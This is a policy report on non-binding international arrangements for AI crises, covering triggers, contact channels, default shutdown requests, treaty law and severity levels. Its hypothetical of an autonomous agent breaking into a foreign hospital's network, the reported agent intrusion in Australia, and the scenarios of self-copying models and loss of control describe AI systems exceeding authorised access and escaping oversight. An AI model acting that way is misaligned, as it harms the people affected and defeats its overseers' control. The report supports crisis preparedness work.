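# Non-binding arrangements agreed in advance for AI crises, and whether they shorten the response

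## What these arrangements are and which delays they can cut

A contingency arrangement for AI crises is a set of rules, agreed in advance, on what each party will do if a specified event occurs. The parties may be governments, AI companies or scientific bodies. The rules typically cover who calls whom and what each party does first. An arrangement is non-binding if it creates no obligation under international law, so a government that departs from it may face political consequences but does not break that law. Interest in non-binding arrangements comes partly from the lack of a binding alternative. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, that binding and enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI is close to impossible at present, and that states and companies must therefore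 prepare for a crisis.

In a hypothetical case, a company in one country runs an autonomous AI agent, a program that carries out a long task without a person approving each step. While searching for data, the agent gets into the network of a hospital in another country and starts changing files. The hospital's technicians notice logins they can't explain and call their national cyber agency, which traces the traffic to a rented server in a third country and eventually to the company. By then it is Saturday night, and the engineers who could stop the agent in minutes are asleep. The only number the agency can find for the company is a sales line, and nobody on duty knows which ministry in the company's country deals with AI.

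Most of this story is plausible. In *Health care's emerging risk*, Bettelheim (2026) reported for the news site Axios that unauthorised agents are becoming a security problem for hospitals. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), an account of a closed meeting of 36 experts in London, describes a similar case in which a model from one country runs on infrastructure in another and causes an incident in a third. The missing telephone number also has a real parallel. In *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system*, Whiteman, Gold and Saltman reported for CNN that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian health statistics database, and that the company sent its notice of 10 September 2026 to a public mailbox. According to Australia's prime minister, the responsible minister heard five days late as a result. The intrusion dated from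 June, so that delay did not prolong it, but the same delay would prolong the hospital incident.

### Incident, crisis, trigger, default

An AI incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or acts outside what its operator authorised. The hospital break-in is an incident from the first improper login. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, uses the term more narrowly. In *Name it to tame it*, it limits "AI incident" to events that lead to actual harm, including disruption of critical infrastructure, and classes potential harm as an "AI hazard". An agent that moved through the hospital's network without damaging anything would be a hazard under that definition. This matters because a duty to notify that depends on harm does not start until someone has established the harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues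 (2026) found that the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, both in most cases require a company to report only once harm has occurred.

An AI crisis is an AI incident serious and fast enough that governments must decide under time pressure, often together with other governments. Whether an incident is a crisis depends more on the deadline than on the size of the damage. The OECD uses the term "AI disaster" for great damage. techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms* reproduces the definition, under which an AI disaster disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. An AI agent that corrupts one hospital's medication database has not caused a disaster in that sense, but the incident may still be a crisis if the agent is moving towards the next hospital. The most serious kind of crisis is loss of control, in which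 an AI system operates outside human control and control is hard to regain.

Suppose the two countries in the hospital case had agreed on an arrangement in advance. It would need a trigger, the stated event or threshold that puts it into operation, such as an AI system run from one party's territory entering a hospital network in the other's without permission. It would also need an incident channel, a standing line with named contacts through which one party tells the other. And it might include a default action, a step that a party takes once the trigger is met unless someone with authority decides otherwise. Here the default might be that the company's government asks the company to suspend the agent. That request would go out even if the official with authority over it could not be reached, whereas without a default the agent would keep running until the official made a decision.

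These arrangements could call for many different actions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists several that an AI provider could take, such as revoking access to a model, isolating the machines that run it, or rolling back to a version known to be safe. AI developers already use a related tool within their own firms, called "if-then commitments". *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) explains that these tie a predefined dangerous capability to a predefined safety measure. They settle who acts and how, without anyone having to predict when action will be needed.

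### Drafts, treaties and national plans

Governments keep other documents for emergencies that look much like an agreed arrangement and do different work.

An off-the-shelf draft is a text written in advance that nobody has yet accepted. The Chatham House paper recommends preparing such drafts for AI and gives the Kigali Amendment of 2016 as a precedent. That amendment added hydrofluorocarbons, a class of refrigerant gases, to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer. A US-led draft had been ready for years, and governments could adopt a text relatively quickly once they aligned politically. The precedent is limited evidence on speed. The result was a treaty amendment, the states had agreed nothing beforehand, and the example comes with no estimate of how long the same deal would have taken without a draft. The change in politics may explain the timing just as well as the draft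 does. The example also concerns the speed of making rules rather than of stopping an emergency. In the hospital case, a ready draft would give two governments something to sign next month, but the cyber agency would still have no number to call on Saturday night.

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. It could contain the same telephone numbers and default actions as a non-binding arrangement. The two differ in what happens if a party ignores them and in what a government must do at home before they take effect. For a treaty, those steps usually include ratification, the formal act by which a state consents to be bound.

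A purely national emergency plan can tell a country's own hospitals and ministries what to do, but it does not commit any foreign official to answer the phone. China has such a plan. According to The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and national guidelines add severity levels and a four-phase response. An international channel also needs a national plan behind it. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud servers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need. A contact who cannot answer those questions can do little more than take a message. The Future Society also says that unclear authority in a crisis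 wastes critical time, and that many organisations have response plans they have never tested.

*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes how Israeli and Jordanian responders coordinated their response to a simulated earthquake and developed a joint operating procedure for it. The paper argues that the same structure could serve AI laboratories, cloud providers and regulators: a common definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of evidence, and set terms for independent access to that record. The analogy is useful but imperfect. Unlike an earthquake, an AI incident may go unnoticed, investigators may have to work out who caused it, and a company may have a reason to keep quiet about it.

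### Rules about an AI system and rules for dealing with it

The phrase "rules for human-AI interaction in a crisis" can mean two things, which people sometimes confuse. The first is rules between people about an AI system, such as which ministry calls which, what the company must disclose, and who asks for a shutdown. The second is rules for how people deal with the system itself, such as who may instruct it, who may stop it, and who may act on its output.

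The hospital case raises questions of both kinds. If a technician finds that the agent responds to text left in a file, may she order it to leave? Should the company's duty engineer halt it halfway through rewriting a medication database, or let it finish that operation? May investigators rely on the agent's own account of which files it changed? Emergency services face milder versions of these questions whenever they use AI tools. PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management* summarises European scientific advice for that setting, which is to keep humans at the centre of decisions and to train staff on both AI and non-AI tools.

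Arrangements between governments mostly set rules for how people deal with each other, but they depend on rules for handling the AI system itself. A ministry's promise that a company will suspend an agent within the hour is of little use if nobody on the night shift has the authority to do it, or if the switch does not work. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail altogether if a system has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

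### Where the hours go

Response time is the time from the start of an incident to the first effective action against it. In a cross-border case it divides into six stages:

1. Detect: someone notices that something is wrong.
2. Attribute: investigators establish that an AI system is involved, which one, and who runs it.
3. Reach the counterpart: the affected side finds a person on the other side who can do something.
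4. Agree what may be shared: both sides settle which logs, names and technical details can cross the border.
5. Decide: someone with authority chooses a response.
6. Act: engineers carry it out and it takes effect.

Cybersecurity practice usually divides the response differently. *A Blueprint for Collaborative Cybersecurity Operations Centres* (2026) lists detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery. These stages don't show the time two parties lose finding each other and deciding what they may disclose. Disclosure can take longer than expected because the hospital's logs contain patient data, the company's contain trade secrets, and the company's lawyers will worry that any disclosure will look like a confession. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds value in the principle that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of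 wrongdoing, because this encourages companies to share information quickly.

The figures below are invented. They show how the arithmetic works and measure nothing.

| Stage | Hours without an arrangement | Hours with one |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 24 | 24 |
| Attribute | 36 | 36 |
| Reach the counterpart | 12 | 1 |
| Agree what may be shared | 48 | 2 |
| Decide | 24 | 6 |
| Act | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 150 | 75 |

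The arrangement halves the response time. Of the 75 hours it saves, 46 come from settling in advance what the parties may share, 18 from quicker decisions, and only 11 from having the right telephone number, which is the part that most people think of first. (The Australian mailbox cost five days, or 120 hours, so the invented 12 may be too kind.)

Of the 75 hours that remain, 60 are spent on detection and attribution, which an agreement on contacts and actions does not shorten. Even if reaching the counterpart, agreeing on disclosure and deciding took no time, the response would take 66 hours. The agreement also saves a smaller share of the time when detection is slower. If the hospital had taken ten days to notice the agent instead of one, the agreement would have cut the total from 366 hours to 291, or by about a fifth. Detection can take even longer. Whiteman and colleagues reported that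 OpenAI learned only in August what its agent had done in Australia in June.

A contact list does not address some causes of slow detection. Gomez and colleagues describe a "detection asymmetry" in which, for most types of AI incident, almost only the developer can see the early signs, and the developer has the least incentive to report them. Somani and colleagues add that governments and developers have no common framework for recognising a loss of control and no clear threshold for when one should trigger an emergency response.

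An arrangement could also shorten attribution if it covers more than contacts and actions. *A Blueprint for Collaborative Cybersecurity Operations Centres* proposes centres that continuously pool what they observe, which should help them identify the cause and origin of an attack sooner. If pooled logs halved the 36 hours of attribution in the example, the total would fall from 75 hours to 57. However, the mechanisms for this are still under development, and it would require far more trust than exchanging telephone numbers. Some actions can also start before attribution is complete. The hospital's government could have the rented server cut off while investigators are still working out whose agent is on it. The stages would then overlap, so adding their durations together would overstate the delay.

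In a small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities against a library of AI crisis scenarios and ranked them under several decision rules. Mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked highest under nearly every rule. Under a stricter rule, which counted only capabilities able to break the chain of events, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed systems in 32%. This suggests that coordination helps in many crises but seldom ends one by itself. The results are tentative, as the team acknowledges, because it had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

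### Two claims

The case for non-binding arrangements rests on two claims that need separate evidence.

One claim is that parties that have settled contacts, disclosure and first steps beforehand respond sooner than parties that have not. This claim does not depend on legal form, so a treaty with the same contents should work as well. Testing it requires comparing response times with and without preparation and ruling out other explanations, since countries that prepare together may also be richer, friendlier or more practised. Chatham House concedes, however, that whether anyone uses a prepared text, draft or binding, still depends on political will at the time.

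The other claim is that the non-binding form lets governments prepare sooner, because they can put such an arrangement in place while a treaty would still be under negotiation or awaiting ratification. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) gives a reason to think that little is lost by this, since transparency without legal commitment may be enough to raise the capacity to coordinate substantially. That claim is tentative, and testing it would require evidence on how long each form takes to conclude and whether parties keep to a non-binding rule when doing so is against their interests. If they do not, an early arrangement may not shorten the response.

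## How they differ from treaties in law

Whether a non-binding text lets governments prepare sooner depends on which of a treaty's procedural steps it can skip. Suppose the two countries in the hospital case must choose between a treaty and a non-binding text to record their trigger, their two contact points and a promise that the company's government will ask the company to suspend the agent.

### The path of a treaty

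Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, which sets the general rules, a document can be a treaty whatever its title. In most large treaties, signing does not yet oblige a state to carry out the terms. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, explains that under Article 18 of the Convention signatories must still avoid steps that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. In the hospital case, that duty might stop a signatory from passing a law against sharing incident data, but it would not oblige anyone to answer the phone.

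Each state then seeks approval under its own constitution and, once it has it, ratifies the treaty, usually by depositing a formal document with the government or organisation that keeps the treaty. The treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified to meet the conditions in its text. From then on, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires the parties to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 prevents them from citing their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A party that wants to leave follows the treaty's withdrawal clause. If there is no such clause and the other parties do not consent, it can leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. It must then give at least twelve months' notice.

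Domestic approval procedures vary considerably between countries. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify a treaty. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020), in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, note that this is the only process the US constitution specifies for making international agreements. The Senate has no deadline for giving its consent. The US signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 and has still not ratified it, although it accepts much of its content as customary law.

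Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which normally meets every two months, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The president then ratifies those it approves. The State Council, the country's cabinet, can approve lesser agreements on its own. The Communist Party leadership settles major questions before they reach the Standing Committee, so a long delay probably reflects the leadership's hesitation rather than a lost vote.

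In the UK, the government lays a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and may ratify it if neither House objects. A treaty can wait much longer before it is laid. The UK signed a convention against the fixing of sports competitions in December 2018 and laid it before Parliament in June 2026, seven and a half years later, according to the UK Government's *Statement to Parliament regarding the Council of Europe Convention on the Manipulation* (2026). For a protocol on mutual assistance in criminal matters, the gap was about nine months, according to the UK Parliament's *Third Additional Protocol, done at Valletta on 19 September 2025* (2026). Both delays arose before the 21 days began, inside government, where a treaty may need new legislation or have low priority. A non-binding text could wait just as long if no minister considered it urgent.

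### The shorter path

Like a treaty, a non-binding text needs negotiation, and lawyers and other ministries will want to read it before anyone commits to it. A minister or agency head can then approve it without a vote in the legislature, and it takes effect on the date stated in it, without waiting for a set number of ratifications.

Many kinds of government body can also make such a text. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts that clarifies and develops international law, is preparing guidance on these texts. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) is a report on that work by the chair of the Commission's drafting committee. The committee's draft covers texts made by states and by government organs, agencies and territorial units, but it leaves open whether national law allows a given body to make one. The two cyber agencies in the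 hospital case might therefore be able to make the arrangement between themselves.

Neither agency would gain any power over the company by doing so. If a ministry has no legal authority to order the agent's suspension, a promise to a foreign government does not create that authority. In the UK and many other countries, a treaty would not create it either until the legislature passed a law. A government that wants to promise an order may therefore need legislation whether it uses a treaty or a non-binding arrangement, and passing that legislation can take as long as ratifying a treaty. A government could promise to request the suspension without a new law, but the company could refuse.

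### How lawyers tell them apart

The parties' intention decides whether a text is binding, and drafters signal that intention through their choice of words. As a treaty, the central promise in the hospital arrangement might read:

> Each Party shall request the operator to suspend the AI system within one hour of receiving a notification under Article 3.

The non-binding version asks for the same action:

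> Each Participant intends to request the operator to suspend the AI system within one hour of receiving a notification under paragraph 3.

"Shall" is the usual verb of obligation in treaties, and the Council of Europe's AI convention uses it throughout, as in "Each Party shall". British drafters often replace it with "will" in a non-binding text. That is less safe than "intends to", because not all governments understand "will" in the same way. Fife's statement lists differing national uses of the same term as a practical difficulty. "Participant" and "paragraph" also avoid treaty vocabulary. For the same reason, the International Law Commission's committee chose "adoption" of a non-binding text over "conclusion", which is a term in the Vienna Convention.

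Lawyers also treat a clause on entry into force, or one that sends disputes to a court, as a sign that a text is a treaty. The UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN, so a government that registers a text presumably regards it as binding. The clearest sign that a text is not a treaty is a sentence stating that it creates no rights or obligations under international law.

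The Commission's drafting committee considered making that sentence conclusive but decided against it. In the version that Fife presented on 5 June 2026, an express statement is "normally sufficient" to show that the participants did not intend to be bound, but other provisions may contradict it. For example, a text might disclaim all obligation but also provide for compulsory dispute settlement. Some members wanted the statement to create a presumption that the text is non-binding, while others feared that this would let governments deny obligations that the rest of the text plainly contained. If a text has no such statement, the draft calls for a case-by-case assessment of all the indications together.

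The International Law Commission's guidance on non-binding agreements is unfinished. Fife recommended that the full Commission provisionally adopt five draft conclusions, and the committee left the list of indicators for a later session. The Commission plans to cover the possible legal consequences of these agreements in a third report.

A document's title can suggest the wrong legal status, as two judgments of the International Court of Justice show. In 2009 Kenya and Somalia signed a "memorandum of understanding", a title governments often give to non-binding texts, about their maritime boundary. Somalia later argued that the memorandum had no force without ratification, which its parliament had refused. The court held in 2017 that it was a binding treaty. The text provided for entry into force on signature, and Kenya had registered it with the UN. In 2025 the court found that a document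 called a convention, on which Gabon relied against Equatorial Guinea, was not a treaty with the force of law. Ministries that want a non-binding crisis arrangement therefore need to check its final clauses as carefully as its title, because an entry-into-force clause copied from an older agreement could make it binding.

### Binding without ratification

The Somali case also shows that an agreement can bind a state that has not ratified it. Ratification is one of several ways states consent to a treaty, and the Vienna Convention lets them consent by signature alone if that is what they intend.

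| Instrument | Binding under international law? | Ratification |
|---|---|---|
| Ratified treaty in force | Yes | Complete |
| Executive agreement (US) | Yes | No two-thirds vote in the Senate |
| Treaty applied provisionally | Yes, for the parts applied | Still pending |
| Treaty signed but awaiting ratification | No, apart from the duty not to defeat its purpose | Still pending |
| Non-binding text | No | None needed |

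A US president needs legal authority to conclude an executive agreement, which may come from an earlier statute, a vote of both houses of Congress or the president's own constitutional powers. Other countries can hold the US to such an agreement as they could to a treaty. According to *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023), executive agreements have displaced the Senate's treaty process over decades.

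Provisional application lets states carry out a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force, if the treaty allows it or the negotiating states agree. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main rules for world trade after the Second World War, operated provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. A state can usually end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

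Two governments that wanted a binding hospital arrangement could make it effective on signature, or apply it provisionally while their legislatures considered it. Both options weaken the argument that non-binding texts are faster. A non-binding text has a clear procedural advantage over a treaty that awaits ratification, but a much smaller one over an executive agreement. That smaller advantage comes from easier clearance inside government, because officials worry less about a text that imposes no legal obligation, and a president does not have to identify a legal basis for it.

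### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Ten parties, including the US, the UK and the EU, signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024. According to the Law Gazette, a British legal publication, it enters into force three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states.

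Two years later the convention was still not in force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories, which do not include China, and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member.

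The EU signed the convention on the first day and ratified it a little over 20 months later. About eighteen of those months passed before the European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). Ratification followed within ten weeks. The EU also had an advantage that other signatories lack, because it could rely on its existing AI Act to carry out the convention, as Portfolio points out, drawing on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh.

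The British government has not said when it will ratify the convention. In June 2026, when a member of the House of Lords asked for a date, the minister replied that the convention was flexible and created no new human rights obligations, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is right, the weight of the obligations cannot be the main reason for the delay. Portfolio suggests two other reasons. Domestic approval takes more work than signing, and once the convention is in force, a conference of its parties will interpret it and monitor compliance, which may leave governments less freedom. Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", a treaty that is binding in form but so far works mostly as a signal, giving its signatories credit for supporting it before they have to do much.

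Being legally binding has not made the convention's terms strict either. The convention applies directly to public authorities. For private companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and must declare how it will do so. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, the EU that it will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine that it will take "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions covering most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effectiveness. A non-binding text could be more specific about what a company's government should do within the first hour.

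The AI convention is limited evidence about how quickly treaties take effect. It is a single case, with no equivalent non-binding agreement for comparison. It is also a broad human rights treaty, and no emergency pressed governments to finish it. A two-page treaty on contact points might move much faster. By contrast, governments concluded two nuclear accident conventions within months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Still, the AI convention shows that early and prominent signatures do not guarantee early ratification, and that a government cannot count on a treaty being in force for a crisis next year.

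### A proposal that needs binding force

Some goals require more than a promise to communicate in a crisis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the US and China lead a coalition to stop work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers such systems likely to cause human extinction.

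The proposed limits are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The agreement would ban training runs above a strict threshold, for example 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. To check compliance, the coalition would track AI chips from the factory onwards and prohibit large clusters outside monitored sites. The suggested limit for unmonitored clusters is the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also restrict research that could make models more capable without more computation. Enforcement would start with sanctions and visa bans, followed by stronger measures to disrupt a project if those failed.

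The hospital arrangement requires nothing of its parties until an agent breaks in, whereas MIRI's agreement would impose heavy burdens from the first day. Compliance would also be harder to verify. A caller knows at once if a ministry does not answer the phone, but a hidden training run might go unnoticed for months. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so each side would need strong assurance about the other. Their plan also depends on legal prohibitions on research, which many countries could not impose without legislation. Binding form and domestic approval help make such commitments credible.

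The same features make the agreement hard to conclude. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. For now, their full text is a ready-made draft, with a plan for building up to it in stages. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to a model's training process or its confidential weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). They also see no incentive for the US to constrain its industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home. MIRI's plan would check chips first and makes special provision for the US and China each to carry out their own verification, but it would still begin with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports a European Parliament resolution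 that also seeks binding rules, calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

### The case for the non-binding form

Bradley and colleagues find that non-binding texts increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements in US practice, and that many of the most consequential recent US agreements have been wholly or largely non-binding. Officials evidently find these texts useful, but not necessarily because they are faster. A president may choose one mainly because Congress would reject anything else.

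Non-binding arrangements are still faster where the alternative is a Senate vote or a wait for other countries to ratify. They are also easier to revise. An arrangement that names a contact point or defines a trigger by what AI agents can currently do may be out of date within a year. Officials can replace a paragraph of a non-binding text by exchanging letters, while a formal treaty amendment often has to be ratified. Drafters of binding agreements can reduce this problem by giving a small body the power to make changes. Scher and colleagues do this with an executive council whose first members would be the US and China, and they require few parties to agree to a change so that the agreement stays flexible.

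A non-binding text may also be acceptable to rivals. Wilkinson and colleagues describe obstacles to constraint and inspection. A promise to notify the other side of an incident requires neither, and a government can make it without conceding that its rival may limit what it builds. However, the less a text requires of rivals, the less their agreement can be attributed to its non-binding form, since they might have accepted the same modest promise in a treaty.

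Companies can also take part in non-binding arrangements. The Vienna Convention covers only agreements between states, so an AI company cannot become a party to a treaty under it, even though its engineers may be the only people able to stop an agent. Two governments and a company could set out all their roles in one non-binding text, but the International Law Commission's guidance would not cover the company's part, because Fife's committee deliberately excluded private entities. According to Fife's statement, a text that is not binding under international law may still bind a participant under domestic law, and a company's promise could in some circumstances amount to a contract.

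### Objections and replies

Critics argue that a commitment without legal force is weak. In the House of Lords exchange, the member who asked about ratification said that voluntary commitments had clearly failed to hold governments or AI developers to account. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that non-binding codes may merely record the current deadlock. In *Nonbinding International Agreements*, Hathaway writes that a binding agreement gives negotiators a directly enforceable commitment, possible help from domestic courts, and a signal to other states. She adds that breaking a binding agreement may damage a state's reputation and provoke reciprocal penalties, even when there is little prospect of enforcement in court.

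The argument that legal force matters little is fairly strong for the first hours of a crisis. No court will order a ministry to answer the phone on a Saturday night, so treaties and non-binding arrangements both depend on trained staff and on the wish to receive help in return next time. The argument is weaker when the promised action is expensive. Suspending one misbehaving agent costs a company little, but shutting down its main product for a week could cost a fortune, and its government would come under heavy pressure to ignore a promise that isn't legally binding. The government might break a binding rule under that pressure too, but it would face more serious consequences for doing so.

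Non-binding arrangements are also easier to leave. In May 2018 the US announced that it was leaving the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the Obama administration had described as a set of political commitments, and no notice period applied. In February 2019 the US gave notice that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia. That treaty was ratified and binding, but it allowed the US to leave after giving Russia six months' warning. That interval could matter a great deal in a crisis arrangement, because an incident that damages relations between two governments may also make one of them want to stop taking calls. A non-binding text can include a notice period, but a government that ignores it commits no legal breach.

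*Collective decision making in international governance* reports that some lawyers fear the spread of non-binding instruments will make traditional treaties less appealing. A note by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO) describes the challenge as balancing legal certainty against flexibility. In the case of AI crises, a government with a telephone line in place may feel less need to negotiate limits, but the line could equally well build the trust that such negotiations require. Neither effect has been established, and a government that would not have signed a treaty anyway gives up nothing by agreeing to a contact point.

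Legislators see less of non-binding arrangements than of binding ones. As Bradley and colleagues explain, the US rules for binding agreements did not traditionally cover non-binding ones. The executive branch did not collect them centrally or report them systematically to Congress, and the public often could not read them. Recent legislation has closed some of these gaps, but substantial ones remain. Poor record-keeping is also a problem in an emergency, because a duty officer cannot use an arrangement that another department never told her about. Much of this can be fixed without losing speed. A government can bring a text into effect at once, then report it to the legislature, enter it in a central register, and publish everything except the contact details and sensitive technical annexes. However, reporting afterwards gives legislators less influence than a vote beforehand, and they may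 reasonably want a vote on an arrangement that commits a government to shut down a major AI service.

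## How the rules are drafted before a crisis

The two governments in the hospital case must now write a text a duty officer can follow on a Saturday night. Wilkinson and colleagues set three conditions for the "off-the-shelf" strategies they recommend. They were thinking mainly of agreements that might follow a crisis, but the conditions also suit an arrangement for the first hours.

States must settle the core of the text early: its scope and function, the main obligations, the political and technical vocabulary, the means of carrying it out and, in general terms, how to manage compliance. The rest should be modular, so that governments can choose the sectors, actors and institutions that fit the crisis. Whoever carries out the strategy must be ready to use existing enforcement bodies, alone or alongside new ones. In the hospital case, the core might be a call between two agencies and a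 request to suspend the agent. Separate annexes could cover hospitals, banks and power grids, and the existing bodies would be the two cyber agencies.

The paper also advises drafters to leave complex questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty to a later stage of approval. That makes a text easier to agree on, and a non-binding arrangement can leave enforcement out indefinitely. But some of the other questions arise on the first night of a crisis. An official who doesn't know who would bear the loss if the alarm proved false may hesitate to ask the company to suspend a profitable agent. If the agent runs on a server in a third country, somebody has to know whom to ask to cut it off. Drafters can safely defer questions that the parties could settle after the emergency, but they need at least a rough answer to any that would delay the first call.

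There is little evidence for these conditions. Wilkinson and colleagues illustrate them with the Kigali draft but do not compare strategies that met them with strategies that did not.

Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading researchers from China, the West and elsewhere, called for similar preparations in a statement issued in Venice in September 2024. In the text reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they ask states to agree on the technical and institutional measures they need to prepare for advanced AI, and propose an international body to bring states' AI safety authorities together. Those authorities would commit to model registration and disclosures, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an account from the research organisation FAR.AI. A ministry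 that agreed with all of these proposals would still have to write the triggers and deadlines itself.

### A trigger that a duty officer can test

A channel without a trigger, like the one the US and China have announced for AI incidents, leaves each side to guess when the other expects a call. The most detailed work on writing triggers is by Gomez and colleagues, who built eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident should escalate to international coordination, prompt an alert to other countries, or go no further. Three kinds of event escalate at once, before anyone has shown harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of a model's weights from the developer's control, and the developer's loss of control over the system. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.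 Gomez and colleagues think such an early trigger is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results.

Triggers that require harm miss these events. Under SB 53, the removal of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The law also sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which a break-in at one hospital would probably not reach. One trigger in the EU AI Act has a different problem. It applies when someone infringes EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which no duty officer can establish in an evening.

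DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, sets measurable thresholds, including more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, two or more member states involved, and a cost above €100,000. It also requires firms to add together related incidents with the same root cause. Under such a rule, ten small intrusions by one agent would count as a single large one.

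Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten incidents. Five called for escalation, two for an alert and three for no further action. AI-assisted, state-sponsored cyber-espionage called for immediate escalation, but strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent called only for an alert, and an alleged ricin plot called for no further action. The exercise is good for finding definitions that don't work. It is less useful for showing how an official would manage at night, because the people who applied the criteria had written them and were under no time pressure.

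Some harms are continuous, with no clear start or end. OpenAI's figures imply that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, so a trigger based on that harm would always be active. Gomez and colleagues suggest acting on an abnormal change in the rate instead, as banks do with fraud losses. That rule is sensible for routine monitoring, but a crisis arrangement can leave it out.

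### If-then rules inside companies

AI developers set out their if-then commitments in frontier safety policies. Each policy states which dangerous capabilities the company will test for, what result crosses a threshold, and which safeguards the company will then apply. For example, if a model could give an amateur serious help with a biological weapon, the company withholds the model until stronger safeguards are in place. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released a framework in July 2025 that uses two thresholds. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on further development or release.

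China's emergency law divides a response into four phases: prevention, early warning, rescue and rebuilding. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* argues that companies' safety policies fit the first two. The paper compares its approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than to fire escapes.

Rules drafted before a crisis need to cover the response as well as prevention. Once an AI agent is inside a network, a cyber agency can learn little about whom to call from a test that the company ran before release. China's guidelines for generative AI services, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity and propose protocols for all four phases of incident response. But they are meant for companies that provide AI services, and a foreign agency with an urgent report would need a different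 arrangement.

Company policies could still supply a shared vocabulary, since the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the new state laws in the US rely on similar documents. But Somani and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks differ in how they escalate a risk, so an arrangement that borrowed one developer's levels might not fit another's. The researchers recommend that developers write well-defined escalation protocols and train with them regularly.

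### Severity levels and default actions

Severity levels let drafters reserve drastic actions for the worst events. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes three classes of response for catastrophic incidents. Class 0 includes using kill switches, monitoring more closely and isolating particular systems. Class 1 extends to shutting down parts of a national network and denying the AI system computing power. Class 2 includes cutting off electricity and production, and allows catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse.

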